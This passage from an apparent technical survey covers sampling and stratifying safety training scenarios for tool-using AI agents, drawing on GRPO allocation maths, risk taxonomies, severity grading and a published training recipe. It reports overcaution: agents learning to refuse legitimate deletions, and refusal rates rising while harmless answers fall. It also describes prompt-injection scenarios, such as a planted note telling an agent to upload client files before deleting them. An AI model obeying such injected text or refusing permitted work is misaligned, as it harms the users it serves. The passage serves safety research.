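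Applied literally, this rule can produce an extreme mix. In the three-stratum survey example, with severity weights of 1, 10 and 1,000, it assigns 85% of training to high-stakes scenarios. An agent trained on this mix would get little practice at ordinary work and have a strong incentive to be timid. To give the agent extra practice on rare strata without changing the original objective, a developer can multiply each scenario's contribution by the importance weight $W_h/q_h$, as Rolf and colleagues describe and as *FIRE* (2022) does for rare server failures in reinforcement learning.

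Panaganti and colleagues maximise performance in the worst group, an objective that needs no population shares. They describe this as a game in which one player trains the model and an adversary raises the weight of whichever groups currently have the highest loss. Applied to scenarios stratified by danger, this would direct training at the stratum where the agent does worst. It would ignore severity unless the developer built severity into the loss, and the adversary could keep a high weight on a stratum with a broken grader indefinitely.

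Oversampling rare groups can make sense even for a developer who cares only about average error. Rolf and colleagues model a group's error as the sum of a constant, a term proportional to $n_g^{-p}$, where $n_g$ is the group's sample size, and a term that depends on the total sample size. Under this model, the first few examples from a rare group reduce that group's error more than the same number of extra examples would reduce a common group's error. If the groups differ only in size, the best sampling rate is proportional to $W^{1/(1+p)}$, where $W$ is the group's population share. With $p = 1$, this is the square-root power rule from survey statistics, and a group with a 1% share should get about 9% of the sample. With $p = 0.5$, it should get about 4.5%.

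Those figures depend on a curve that some groups don't follow. *Representation Matters* fitted it to data in which every group improved as its share grew. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) tried the same curve on fine-tuned classifiers and found that some groups didn't improve at all as their share grew. The fitted parameters also changed a lot when the researchers included or excluded a few data points. Neither paper trained agents by reinforcement learning, so a developer would have to measure the curve for each stratum before relying on it.

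### The variance that counts is the gradient's

Neyman allocation sends more rollouts to strata where outcomes vary more, but training requires an estimate of the gradient. *Accelerating Minibatch Stochastic Gradient Descent using Stratified Sampling* (Zhao and Zhang, 2014) bounds the expected progress of a training step by a gain from following the true gradient minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the estimated gradient. Reducing that variance therefore allows more progress per step.

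A trainer can reduce that noise by giving some scenarios more rollouts than others. Suppose group $b$ supplies a fraction $q_b$ of the scenarios in a batch, each scenario there gets $n_b$ rollouts, and $v_b$ is the variance of the gradient from a single rollout. The noise is then roughly $\sum_b q_b v_b/n_b$. If the budget allows $\bar{n}$ rollouts per scenario on average, the constraint is $\sum_b q_b n_b = \bar{n}$. With a multiplier $\mu$ on the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives

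$$-\frac{q_b v_b}{n_b^2} + \mu q_b = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n_b = \sqrt{\frac{v_b}{\mu}} = \bar{n}\,\frac{\sqrt{v_b}}{\sum_j q_j \sqrt{v_j}}$$

Panaganti and colleagues prove this square-root rule for groups defined by difficulty, but the derivation works for any partition. A group's share $q_b$ cancels, so the number of rollouts per scenario doesn't depend on how common the group is. The group's total number of rollouts is proportional to $q_b\sqrt{v_b}$, which is Neyman allocation with the sampling rate in place of the population share.

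Measuring $v_b$ directly takes a lot of computation in a model with billions of weights, so trainers estimate it from the success rate $p$. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that with pass-or-fail rewards, the gradient variance is proportional to $p(1-p)$ for Dr. GRPO and RLOO, two close relatives of GRPO. The proof assumes that a rollout's reward is uncorrelated with the size of its gradient, which the paper supports with a statistical test. The number of rollouts should then be proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

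Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Allocate, How to Learn?*, derive the same principle, with rollouts in proportion to the standard deviation of the gradient. They then use $p(1-p)$ itself as a stand-in for the standard deviation, without taking the square root. The difference is large for rare failures. Between $p = 0.5$ and $p = 0.01$, $p(1-p)$ falls by a factor of about 25 and its square root by a factor of about five. (A success rate of 99% gives the same values as one of 1%.)

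Suppose the agent passes half of its routine scenarios and 99% of its high-stakes ones, high-stakes scenarios fill an eighth of the batch, and the budget averages eight rollouts per scenario. The square-root rule gives each routine scenario 8.9 rollouts and each high-stakes one 1.8. Allocating in proportion to $p(1-p)$ instead gives 9.1 and 0.4. Fang and colleagues set a minimum and a maximum number of rollouts per prompt, so in a case like this their minimum would determine how many rollouts each high-stakes scenario gets.

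Standard GRPO reduces the contrast somewhat. Because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the squared advantages in a set of rollouts average 1 if the outcomes differ and 0 otherwise. Under Nguyen and colleagues' assumptions, the gradient variance is then proportional to the chance of mixed outcomes. With eight rollouts, that chance is about 13 times as high at $p = 0.5$ as at $p = 0.01$, so the gradient's standard deviation is about 3.6 times as high.

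Either way, the rule gives few rollouts to a stratum where failures are rare, because it minimises noise in the update and a stratum that rarely contributes to the update adds little noise. A severity weight counteracts this. Multiplying a stratum's gradient by 5 also multiplies $\sqrt{v_b}$ by 5, which cancels the whole difference in the example.

### Rare failures seldom produce a signal

GRPO learns only from reward differences between rollouts of the same scenario. If the agent fails a scenario 1% of the time and the trainer runs eight rollouts, the chance that none of them fails is $0.99^8$, or about 92%. When none fails, a pass-or-fail safety reward gives every rollout an advantage of zero. If the reward also covers task completion, the scenario may still produce a gradient, but it only trains the agent to complete the task.

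| Agent's failure rate | No signal with 8 rollouts | No signal with 64 rollouts | Useful scenarios out of 8 (8 rollouts each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 92.3% | 52.6% | 0.6 |
| 10% | 43.0% | 0.1% | 4.6 |
| 30% | 5.8% | under 0.1% | 7.5 |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | 7.9 |

Reserving eight places in every batch for high-stakes scenarios therefore guarantees that the agent attempts them, but not that it learns from them. At a failure rate of 1%, more than half of all batches would contain no useful high-stakes scenario. Doubling the reserved places to 16 would raise the average number of useful ones from 0.6 to 1.2. Keeping eight places but filling them with scenarios that the agent fails 10% of the time would raise it to 4.6 without extra rollouts. However, scenarios chosen because the agent fails them would no longer represent the dangers of that kind that users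 meet.

Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforce-Ada* that signals are often missing because too few rollouts were run. One mathematics model gave only correct answers on 35.3% of prompts when it made four attempts at each, but on just 10.2% when it made 256. They also explain that giving such scenarios more weight can't solve the problem, because any weight multiplied by a zero advantage is zero. More rollouts can reveal the signal, and their method assigns more to prompts that the model rarely solves.

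That method would need changing for rare catastrophes, where the agent nearly always succeeds. Xiong and colleagues set the number of rollouts in proportion to $1/\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the success rate, so a scenario with a 99% success rate gets almost the same number as one with a 100% success rate. Another version of their method keeps sampling until it has collected a set number of successes. A trainer could reverse it and sample until a failure appears, but at a failure rate of 1% this takes 100 rollouts on average, each perhaps involving dozens of tool calls.

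### Mastered strata and forgetting

Dropping a stratum that rarely gives a signal saves compute, and some training recipes do remove mastered tasks, but the agent may then forget how to do them. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, explain how this happens in GRPO. A prompt that the model always solves contributes no gradient, so nothing in the update preserves the model's behaviour on it. Updates from other prompts change the same weights, and the success rate on the mastered prompt can gradually fall.

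They tested this mainly with an eight-billion-weight model on problems that combine images and text. Their method, ReMind, puts a sample of mastered prompts into a queue, periodically reviews them by giving them a few places in the batch, and puts any prompt the model fails at least once back in the queue. The model failed at least once in 269 of 1,275 reviews (21%). This figure overstates forgetting, because a model can solve a prompt eight times out of eight without having mastered it. A model with a steady success rate of 97% would fail at least once in 22% of reviews without forgetting anything.

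A second experiment is more convincing. Qin and colleagues started from one saved copy of the model and reviewed the same mastered prompts either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 training steps. The longer the delay, the further retention fell below the level with immediate review. Review also raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks, from 60.3% with plain GRPO to 64.1% when about 2% of training prompts were reviews. Shares of 1%, 4% and 10% all gave about 63%, so 1% was enough for most of the benefit, and larger shares left less room for new prompts. Choosing review prompts at random from everything the model had already seen also gave about 63%.

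*Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026) proposes a similar safeguard, a separate pool of solved problems that the trainer occasionally retests. It also suggests a pool of problems that the model never solves, to be retried as the model improves. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) measured forgetting differently, by tracking correct solutions that the model could produce before training. GRPO caused severe forgetting, and replaying old solutions as the model began to suppress them cut it to between 0% and 4%. This isn't direct evidence of lost ability, because a model that loses one way of solving a problem may still have another.

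All of this evidence comes from reasoning problems, and the best evidence on the safety of agents with tools suggests the opposite. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one task, the agent must free as much space as possible on a nearly full disk. Plaut trained four models for safety and then for helpfulness alone. On average, the models kept 84% of their safety gain after the second stage, measured against models trained only for helpfulness.

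Plaut used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse attempts collected in advance. His second stage also penalised the model for moving away from its safety-trained version, which probably helped to preserve the gain. An average score over 72 test tasks would barely change if the rate of a catastrophic failure rose from 0.1% to 1%. A trainer's own reviews could miss the rise too, since at a 1% failure rate a check with eight rollouts finds no failures 92% of the time. A review share of about 2% is small enough to be worthwhile for severe strata, but it will detect large regressions much sooner than small ones.

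### Training on one stratum changes the others

Interviewing more people in Zurich tells a statistician nothing new about Geneva and certainly doesn't change anyone there. An agent's strata all depend on the same weights. Let $g_h$ be the gradient of $J_h$. After one small training step of size $\eta$, the expected reward in stratum $k$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta J_k \approx \eta \sum_h q_h \,(g_k \cdot g_h)$$

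The product $g_k \cdot g_h$ is positive if the change that helps in stratum $h$ also helps in stratum $k$, and negative if it hurts there. An agent that learns to check before deleting files may also start to check before cancelling a payment plan, so the payment stratum improves with few scenarios of its own. The same lesson may lead it to ask needless questions in routine clean-ups. The value of one more scenario in a stratum therefore depends on its effects in all the others, which neither $W_h$ nor $S_h$ measures. A scheme with 45 cells has 990 pairs, and their products change as the agent learns.

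The model in *Representation Matters* accounts for transfer with a term for the total sample size, which treats data from every other group as equally useful and never harmful. This term can't represent harmful transfer, such as the drift that Qin and colleagues describe.

Plaut's experiments suggest that harmful transfer between safety and helpfulness can be hard to avoid. Across all his training configurations, safer models were less helpful ($R^2 = 0.77$). Training on both goals at once produced a model on the same trend line, although the data included attempts that scored well on both, for example by gathering information and then offering the user clear options. The two scores were almost unrelated in the training data ($R^2 = 0.01$), so the trade-off seems to have come from how the models learned. If the same holds in reinforcement learning, changing the sampling rates would only trade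 safety against helpfulness, and improving both would require another change, such as different rewards. This is a conjecture, because Plaut varied the training goal and not the mix of strata.

### What carries over from survey statistics

Fixing the number of scenarios per stratum in each batch still reduces variance when the sample trains the agent. If a trainer draws 64 scenarios at random with a high-stakes rate of 12.5%, a batch contains eight high-stakes scenarios on average, but the number typically varies by two or three. Fixed counts remove that source of noise from the gradient. Zhao and Zhang prove that less variance gives a better guarantee of convergence, though only for a class of smooth, bowl-shaped problems that doesn't include training a language model. They choose the counts by Neyman's formula, using the spread of the input data within each stratum rather than of the gradients,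 because recomputing every example's gradient at each step would be impractical.

Floors matter more in training than in measurement. GRPO needs a floor on rollouts because a single rollout has nothing to be compared with, so its advantage is always zero. A floor on sampling rates ensures that strata the agent has mastered are still checked. Panaganti and colleagues build this second floor into their adversary by mixing its chosen weights with a small equal share for every group. If 10% of the places in a batch of 64 were divided equally among 45 cells, each cell would be guaranteed about one scenario every seven batches.

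Severity weights also carry over, but their effect in GRPO depends on where the developer applies them. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the rewards, so a larger penalty has an effect only when rollouts of the same scenario have more than two possible outcomes. If one rollout in eight destroys the photographs and the other seven earn 1, its advantage is −2.65 and theirs are +0.38, whether destroying them earns 0 or −1,000. To make one scenario count for more than another, the developer can raise its stratum's sampling rate or multiply the advantages after GRPO has standardised them. Panaganti and colleagues multiply the advantages for difficult groups and cap the multiplier to keep training stable. For rare failures, raising the sampling rate is safer, because a multiplier does nothing in the 92% of cases with no signal and makes the remaining updates very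 large.

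## Published designs: dividing scenarios by harm, tool and severity

Floors, sampling rates and severity weights all require strata to be defined first. Researchers have defined strata in several ways, mostly to train or test safety classifiers and less often to train agents. The purpose matters because a classifier judges what an agent has done or is about to do, whereas a trainer must choose scenarios before the agent acts.

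### Flat lists and three axes

The simplest design is a flat list of dangers, with one label for each scenario. *AgentDoG* (2026), which presents a safety classifier from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, objects that such lists name known dangers one by one and tend to omit those that arise between an agent and its tools, such as a tampered tool description. It also objects that the lists mix different kinds of label. "Prompt injection", in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads, describes where a risk enters, while "unauthorised access" describes how the risk appears in the agent's behaviour. If a hidden instruction leads an agent to open a confidential folder, both labels fit, so the list doesn't divide scenarios into non-overlapping groups.

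The AgentDoG taxonomy has three axes instead. Risk source is where the danger enters, with eight categories including a malicious user, a malicious web page, a corrupted tool result and the agent's faulty reasoning. Failure mode is what the agent does wrong, with 14 categories such as acting without confirmation or giving a tool the wrong parameters. Real-world harm is the consequence, with ten categories such as privacy, financial and physical harm. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same axes to test safety classifiers. Its annotators give every unsafe trajectory (the full record of an attempt) one label per axis: the earliest factor that made the situation unsafe, the dominant unsafe behaviour and the principal consequence.

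Suppose a consultant tells an agent to "clear unnecessary files". Someone has planted a note among the files with instructions for agents to upload each folder to an outside address before deleting it. The agent uploads the clients' tax returns and then deletes the only copy. If the flat list contains prompt injection, unauthorised access, data leaks and data loss, all four labels fit. A developer who files the scenario under prompt injection will miss it when counting data-loss scenarios. With the three axes, the scenario belongs in exactly one cell, because its source is indirect prompt injection, its failure mode is an unconfirmed action and its principal harm is to privacy.

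The label for that cell doesn't record the deletion, because only the principal harm counts. If the agent had ignored the note and simply deleted too much, the harm would be hard to classify, since none of the ten categories is about lost data. The closest is "functional and opportunity harm", a catch-all for poor performance.

The axes in *AgentDoG* also overlap, although the paper calls them "orthogonal". Flawed reasoning by the agent appears as both a risk source and a failure mode, and unauthorised disclosure, a failure mode, will usually lead to privacy harm. The paper classes its own example, unauthorised access, as a harm in the introduction and as behaviour in the next section.

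Three axes are still better than a flat list for partitioning scenarios, but nobody has shown that they produce better training data. Li and colleagues trained a small model on 2,000 trajectories generated from the three axes, and its accuracy on R-Judge, a separate benchmark of agent records, rose from 81.0% to 87.6%. They didn't train a second model on trajectories generated from a flat list, so the gain may have come from the extra data alone.

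*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) adapts the taxonomy to two more kinds of agent: OpenClaw, which keeps its state between sessions and acts across several applications, and Codex, which writes and runs code. It adds categories such as bypassing an approval step or making destructive changes to a code workspace, and gives some existing categories more specific meanings. For example, "failure to validate tool outputs" also covers test results and build logs. An eleventh type of harm covers compliance, legal and auditability problems. The developers use the new taxonomy to train and test classifiers, and use the resulting classifier to filter examples and supply rewards when they train agents, so the taxonomy can indirectly affect an agent's training.

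### What a trainer can know before the attempt

Failure mode is a poor axis for sampling training scenarios because the trainer doesn't know it before running them. A scenario determines the source of risk and the possible harm, but whether and how the agent fails depends on the rollout. In the consultant's folder scenario, the agent may upload the tax returns in one rollout, delete them without asking in another, and ignore the note and do the job properly in a third. Li and colleagues don't have this problem because their generator writes the whole trajectory, including the failure.

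However, a trainer can design a scenario to elicit a particular mistake. Loye and colleagues do this in *RUBAS*, which trains the agent itself. They cross ten risk categories, such as data privacy, financial harm and cybersecurity, with six major patterns of failure, such as ambiguous or risky instructions, poor choice of tools and badly constructed tool arguments. This gives 60 combinations, or 300 if the 30 sub-patterns are counted separately. Each harmful or sensitive scenario targets one combination, but the agent may fail in some other way or not at all.

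Their ten categories don't include lost data either, and several overlap. Fraud could fall under financial harm, crime or breaking the law. Each scenario still belongs to one category, because Loye and colleagues assign the category first. They also sometimes leave the category blank so the generator can choose whatever harm follows from the pattern. In one of their examples, a user gives the ambiguous instruction "clear unnecessary files". Most of the comparison models deleted files, while the agent trained with *RUBAS* asked for confirmation. This is a single example, but it suggests an agent can learn caution about a harm that has no category of its own.

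### Trees and grids

In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict harm before the agent acts. They used a tree-shaped taxonomy that first divides risks by whether they begin with the user, the environment or the agent. The user branch covers harm domains such as fraud and violence, as well as disguised requests and requests for consequential actions. The environment branch lists forms of attack, such as prompt injection, memory poisoning and data theft. The agent branch lists mistakes, such as acting on a wrong assumption or expanding the scope of a request.

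A tree has far fewer groups because its categories add up instead of multiplying. The three branches have four, six and seven categories, or 17 in all. But a developer can't use this tree to request "financial harm caused by an injected email", because harm domains exist only in the user branch. The categories within a branch also overlap, as they do in a flat list. For example, an email with hidden instructions to forward the payroll file counts as prompt injection, goal hijacking and attempted data theft.

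*PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used a two-axis grid to train and test a classifier that checks the plans of robots and other embodied agents. The grid crossed 28 scenes with 12 types of physical hazard, for a total of 336 combinations. After infeasible tasks were removed, 3,294 training tasks remained, or about ten per combination if spread evenly over the grid.

Covering every hazard may matter more than covering every scene, at least for a classifier. The larger of their two classifiers correctly judged 89.6% of plans from familiar categories, 87.6% of plans in scenes absent from its training and 84.8% of plans with hazards absent from its training. Each test set had about 500 plans, so the drop for new scenes is within sampling error, while the drop for new hazards is about twice its standard error.

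| Design | Purpose of the division | How it divides scenarios or trajectories | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentDoG* | Training a classifier | Risk source × failure mode × harm | 1,120 |
| Li and colleagues | Testing classifiers | The same three axes | 1,120 |
| *AgentDoG 1.5* | Training and testing classifiers; rewards for agents | The same axes, with extra categories for each kind of agent | More than 1,120 |
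| Loye and colleagues | Training the agent | Risk category × failure pattern | 60 |
| *JANUS* | Training a classifier | Tree with three origins of risk | 17 |
| Chen and colleagues | Training and testing a classifier | Scene × physical hazard | 336 |

### More cells than scenarios

The three axes in *ATBench* have 8, 14 and 10 categories, which make 1,120 cells. Of the benchmark's 1,000 trajectories, 503 are safe and have no category labels. The 497 unsafe trajectories can fill at most 497 cells, so at least 623 cells (56%) are empty. If they fell into cells at random with equal probability, about 64% of cells would be empty.

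The *AgentDoG 1.5* classifiers learned from only about 1,000 samples, fewer than the 1,120 cells in the original grid. New categories quickly widen this gap. The eleventh harm in *AgentDoG 1.5* would add 112 cells, and seven new categories on each of the other two axes would then bring the total to 15 × 21 × 11, or 3,465. Giving an existing category a more specific meaning adds no cells, so it is worth trying first.

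Balancing each axis separately is much easier than balancing every cell. An even spread of 497 trajectories gives about 62 for each risk source, 36 for each failure mode and 50 for each harm. Li and colleagues therefore report how well classifiers recognise each category on each axis, rather than how well they do in each cell.

A set of scenarios can be balanced on every axis and still miss important combinations. Suppose half of a developer's scenarios involve prompt injection and the other half involve an ambiguous request, while half threaten privacy and the other half threaten data loss. If every prompt injection threatens privacy and every ambiguous request threatens data loss, the agent never encounters an injected instruction to delete something. It may learn to refuse injected instructions to leak confidential files but not injected instructions to delete them.

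Software testers use a compromise called pairwise coverage, which requires every pair of categories from different axes to appear at least once. For axes of 8, 14 and 10 categories, 140 test cases are enough, because the two largest axes form 14 × 10 pairs and a careful arrangement of those cases also covers the other pairs. The 497 unsafe trajectories could cover every pair more than three times. Pairwise coverage won't reveal a problem that needs three particular categories at once, but it would have caught the missing injected deletions.

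A trainer can also drop an axis. Dropping failure mode, which the trainer can't set in advance anyway, reduces the 1,120 cells to 80 combinations of source and harm. That is still too many for a batch of 64, but a training run can cover them over successive batches.

### Combinations that cannot occur

Some cells are empty because the combination makes no sense. Statisticians call these structural zeros, as opposed to sampling zeros, which are possible combinations that the sample happens to lack. For example, the AgentDoG taxonomy defines "inefficient or wasteful execution" as completing a task correctly but using far too many resources. Privacy harm, psychological harm and unfair treatment can hardly be its main consequence. Each of these three harms can be paired with eight sources, so 24 cells are practically impossible. Structural zeros don't occur in the population, so their sampling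 rate should be zero. If the developer requests scenarios for them anyway, the generator will produce nonsense or scenarios that belong in other cells.

Chen and colleagues generated tasks for each combination of scene and hazard, then filtered out infeasible tasks one at a time. This is safer than ruling out whole combinations in advance, because some only look impossible. For example, an agent with a read-only web tool can leak a password by putting it in the address of a page it requests, so a developer who ruled out data leaks for read-only tools would miss this danger.

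### How reliably people and models find the right cell

A fine grid is useful only if scenarios end up in the right cells, and the evidence from *ATBench* isn't encouraging. Li and colleagues chose each trajectory's cell first, then had models write the trajectory and filter out bad ones. Five researchers then checked the results and corrected at least one category label on 129 of the 497 unsafe trajectories (26%), but only five of the 1,000 safe-or-unsafe verdicts.

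In a separate study, three graduate students independently labelled 50 of the unsafe trajectories. They matched the final labels 84.7% of the time on risk source, 84.7% on harm and 67.3% on failure mode. If mistakes on the three axes are independent, a student would choose the right cell about 48% of the time. Even if the mistakes overlap, the figure can't exceed 67.3%. Leaving out failure mode raises the 48% estimate to 72%.

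Language models do much worse. GPT-5.4 identified the source in 33.6% of unsafe trajectories, the failure mode in 13.5% and the harm in 30.2%. A four-billion-parameter version of the AgentDoG classifier, trained for the task, scored 46.8%, 16.5% and 40.6% on the same three measures. Newer models may well do better, and the failure mode scores are low partly because people also confuse some of those categories.

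The models' accuracy depended on the source of the risk. GPT-5.4 recognised 73.8% of cases in which the user was malicious, but almost none in which a tool was secretly malicious. When the danger lay in a tool's description, most of the models attributed it to a more familiar source, such as the user's input or unreliable information. In two-phase sampling, a first-phase check that made the same errors would put too many scenarios in the strata for malicious users and almost none in those for malicious tools. With generated scenarios, the developer at least knows which cell each one was meant for, although the 26% correction rate shows that the generator often misses it.

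### Tool type as an axis

A developer could classify tools by their interface, by the permission they use or by whether their effects are reversible. The file-clearing agent shows how these differ:

| Action | Interface | Permission | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the home directory | Shell | Read | Nothing to reverse |
| Delete build output | Shell | Delete | Yes, one command regenerates it |
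| Delete the only copy of the photographs | Shell | Delete | No |
| Email a confidential file list to the wrong person | Email | Send | No |
| Cancel the storage plan | Payment | Pay | Only until the provider erases the archive |

A tool's interface is the easiest property to record but the least informative, because the same shell can list a folder or erase it. Permission is a better guide to the possible damage, but it describes a particular call, not the whole tool. Reversibility also depends on the starting state, such as whether a backup exists.

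Most scenarios offer the agent several tools, so the developer also needs a rule for choosing one label. It would be more useful to label a scenario by the permission that its most likely serious mistake would use than by its most dangerous tool. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a test of models that monitor agents, gives each scenario between 12 and 25 tools. With that many tools, nearly every scenario is likely to include one that can delete or send something, so labelling scenarios by their most dangerous tool would often fail to separate them.

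None of these designs reports fixed shares for tools by permission or reversibility. Loye and colleagues have 82 simulated environments with 805 tools, but in harmful and sensitive scenarios they pick tools to fit the risk. Li and colleagues draw candidate tools from a pool of 2,084, including simulated tools made to fill gaps in capability. Their trajectories use 1,954 tools from the pool. This provides variety, but it doesn't control how often the agent has tools for deleting data or making payments.

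*AgentDoG 1.5* comes closest to dividing by interface, though only for tests. Its three benchmarks have 1,000 trajectories from general tool-using agents, 500 from OpenClaw and 500 from Codex. Xiong, Hao and colleagues come closest to dividing by permission. One of their categories covers requests to send, publish, purchase, transfer, delete or authorise something, but it is one branch of the tree, not an axis that applies to every scenario.

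Choosing tools to suit the risk may teach an agent to refuse legitimate requests, such as deletions. Loye and colleagues build their benign scenarios from neutral tools. If deletion and payment tools appear mainly in harmful scenarios, an agent could learn to treat the tool itself as the warning sign. The sensitive scenarios in their design, which are legitimate tasks in risky areas, should partly counteract this. Loye and colleagues don't report testing for the problem, but a trainer could check for it by counting how often each permission appears among the benign scenarios, and prevent it by sampling by permission within that group.

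### Labels that look like severity grades

Loye and colleagues label scenarios harmful, sensitive or benign. A scenario is harmful if the request, the context or the likely course of action would violate safety policy or cause material harm. A sensitive scenario has a legitimate purpose but involves a high-risk field or sensitive data, and a benign one involves neither. These labels don't rank scenarios by severity. A request to write an insulting message could count as harmful, and a legitimate request to pay a company's 3,000 employees would count as sensitive, although a mistake with the payroll could do far more damage.

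The labels specify how the agent should respond. Loye and colleagues instruct their generator that in harmful scenarios the agent must not call any tools, unless the risk becomes visible only after a call. In sensitive scenarios it must call between one and four. The labels also determine the weight of helpfulness in the reward, which is 0 in harmful scenarios, 2.5 in sensitive ones and 3 in benign ones.

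Their scoring rules give more weight to "high-impact behaviors" such as calling the right tool or avoiding unsafe arguments. But these weights are relative only to other behaviours in the same scenario. The rubric score always runs from −1 to 1, so losing an archive and misplacing a temporary file can both score −1.

Other labels record the likelihood of harm. The classifier in *JANUS* learns to label a partial trajectory safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe, where "potentially unsafe" means that harm is possible but not certain. When the classifier guards an agent, only the "unsafe" label stops the agent. A small but certain harm can therefore stop an agent when a possible catastrophe wouldn't. Xiong, Hao and colleagues don't weigh the size of the harm against its probability, so a developer who used these labels as severity strata would confuse severity with likelihood.

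The "Harm Score" that Loye and colleagues report from AgentHarm, a benchmark of explicitly malicious requests, also has a misleading name. It measures how fully an agent complies with the requests, not how much damage would follow. An agent that completes a minor fraud could score higher than one that completes half of a devastating attack. A developer could weight AgentHarm's tasks by severity, but would need another source for the weights.

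### Designs that do grade severity

Safety engineers have graded severity for decades. The US Department of Defense's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), has four severity categories. A catastrophic mishap could cause death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. The critical category starts at a loss of $1 million and the marginal category at $100,000, or at correspondingly milder injuries and environmental damage. Anything less is negligible. Unlike the labels in *JANUS*, the standard rates probability separately from severity, and it combines the two ratings in a matrix.

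The thresholds suit weapons programmes better than personal assistants. An agent that emptied a family's $80,000 savings account would cause a negligible mishap by the monetary criterion, as would one that destroyed the only copy of the family's photographs. A developer could keep the four categories and the separate probability scale but would need new thresholds, including one for losses that money can't replace.

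Sun and colleagues say they based their taxonomy on established system-safety frameworks, apparently including this standard, but their five categories and 13 subcategories divide hazards by the kind of consequence rather than its severity. Annotators also mark the turn at which continuing would lead to irreversible harm, and a monitor has to intervene before that turn. This label doesn't measure how much the user could lose.

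Zhong and colleagues graded file accidents by recoverability in three levels, from easy to impossible, which makes a simpler scale for agents. The grades have a clear meaning and need no prices, but they don't reflect the value of what was lost. Permanently deleting a shopping list gets the same grade as permanently deleting an archive. A developer could combine recoverability with a rough estimate of value, but this would add another axis.

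### Agreement on severity

None of these papers reports how well annotators agree on severity; the available figures are for other judgements. Sun and colleagues had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, label each trajectory's risk category and the turns at which danger appeared. The models' agreement was 0.756 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Human reviewers then agreed with 90.4% of the models' annotations. Chen and colleagues compared the majority verdict of three model judges with the consensus of three experts on a random 1% of their training plans (about 137). The two matched in 96.0% of cases, but the only options were "safe" and "unsafe".

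People who largely agree that a plan is unsafe may still disagree about how bad the result would be. For example, two people may agree that an agent shouldn't delete a folder without asking, but only one may assume there is a backup. The 84.7% agreement on kinds of harm in *ATBench* doesn't show agreement about severity either, since two people can both label a case as privacy harm and disagree about whether it involves an email address or a medical record.

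Small disagreements about severity can have large effects on sampling. With the harm values from the survey example, moving a scenario from moderate to high-stakes makes it count 100 times as much. A developer can measure disagreement without running any rollouts by asking two people to grade the same few hundred scenarios. Weighted kappa suits an ordered scale because it penalises a disagreement of two levels more than a disagreement of one. If the graders often disagree about the top level, a written rule about backups, recipients and amounts of money will probably help more than adding another axis.

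## Published training recipes: the share each group receives

A developer who has sorted scenarios into strata still has to decide how often to draw from each. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives one of the fullest accounts of this from a model developer. Beam is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights, and Reflection built it mainly for coding, reasoning and tool use.

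### Five per cent of the training mix

Reflection trained two specialist models, called teachers, then merged them. The agentic teacher learned coding, mathematics, web search and tool use. The alignment teacher learned to be safe, accurate and helpful, and it received the dedicated safety training.

That training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Safety examples made up 1.62% of the alignment teacher's examples but only 0.18% of their tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, so the average safety example was about a ninth as long as the average example. If the training loss is an average over tokens, as it often is, 0.18% better indicates how much these examples influenced the model. Shares from different recipes are comparable only if they are measured in the same unit, such as examples or tokens.

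Reflection built the safety examples in rounds. In each round it trained a model, generated prompts that led the model to help with something harmful or refuse something harmless, and added those prompts to the next round's data. The set's contents therefore depend on where earlier models failed, not on how often users make such requests.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, safety tasks had a fixed weight of 5% in the alignment teacher's mix, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. Harmful tasks made up about 4.2% of the mix and harmless safety tasks about 0.8%. A batch of 512 tasks would contain about 21 harmful tasks and four harmless safety tasks.

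The safety tasks cover every category of harm in the company's policy. They include single requests, longer conversations, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and agentic tasks with injected instructions or dangerous tool calls. Most are single requests, so the other three kinds together make up less than 2.5% of the mix. The agentic tasks, which are closest to the file-clearing example, are only part of that.

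A judge model passes the teacher if the teacher refuses or redirects a harmful request, or answers a harmless one. Where necessary, the judge also receives extra context, such as the intent behind a jailbreak or the unsafe action in an agentic task. It gives each response only a pass or a fail, so minor and catastrophic harms count equally.

Reflection also dropped tasks that the model already handled reliably after fine-tuning. This saves compute, but it leaves no tasks in the safety mix that would reveal the kind of forgetting Qin and colleagues describe.

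The clearest case of stratified sampling in the Beam recipe is the roughly 3% of the mix that teaches the model to answer factual questions only when it knows the answer. Reflection sampled 16 responses to each candidate question and discarded questions on which every response earned the same reward. It sorted the rest into five bands by average reward and drew equally from each band, so that the questions would stay informative throughout training. A developer could do the same with dangerous scenarios, sorting them into bands by failure rate within each kind of harm.

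### Refusals rise, then partly fall back

Reflection tracked results on the conversational part of its own safety test. During reinforcement learning, the rate at which the alignment teacher refused or redirected harmful requests rose by 8.3%, while the rate at which it answered harmless ones fell by 10.5%. During the later merging stage, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 4.4% and the answer rate for harmless ones rose by 9.9%. These are relative changes, not percentage points.

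The released model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones. If each change is relative to the preceding model, and the test stayed the same, the earlier rates can be worked out approximately:

| Model | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 86% | 83% |
| Alignment teacher after reinforcement learning | 93% | 74% |
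| Released model after merging | 88.9% | 81.5% |

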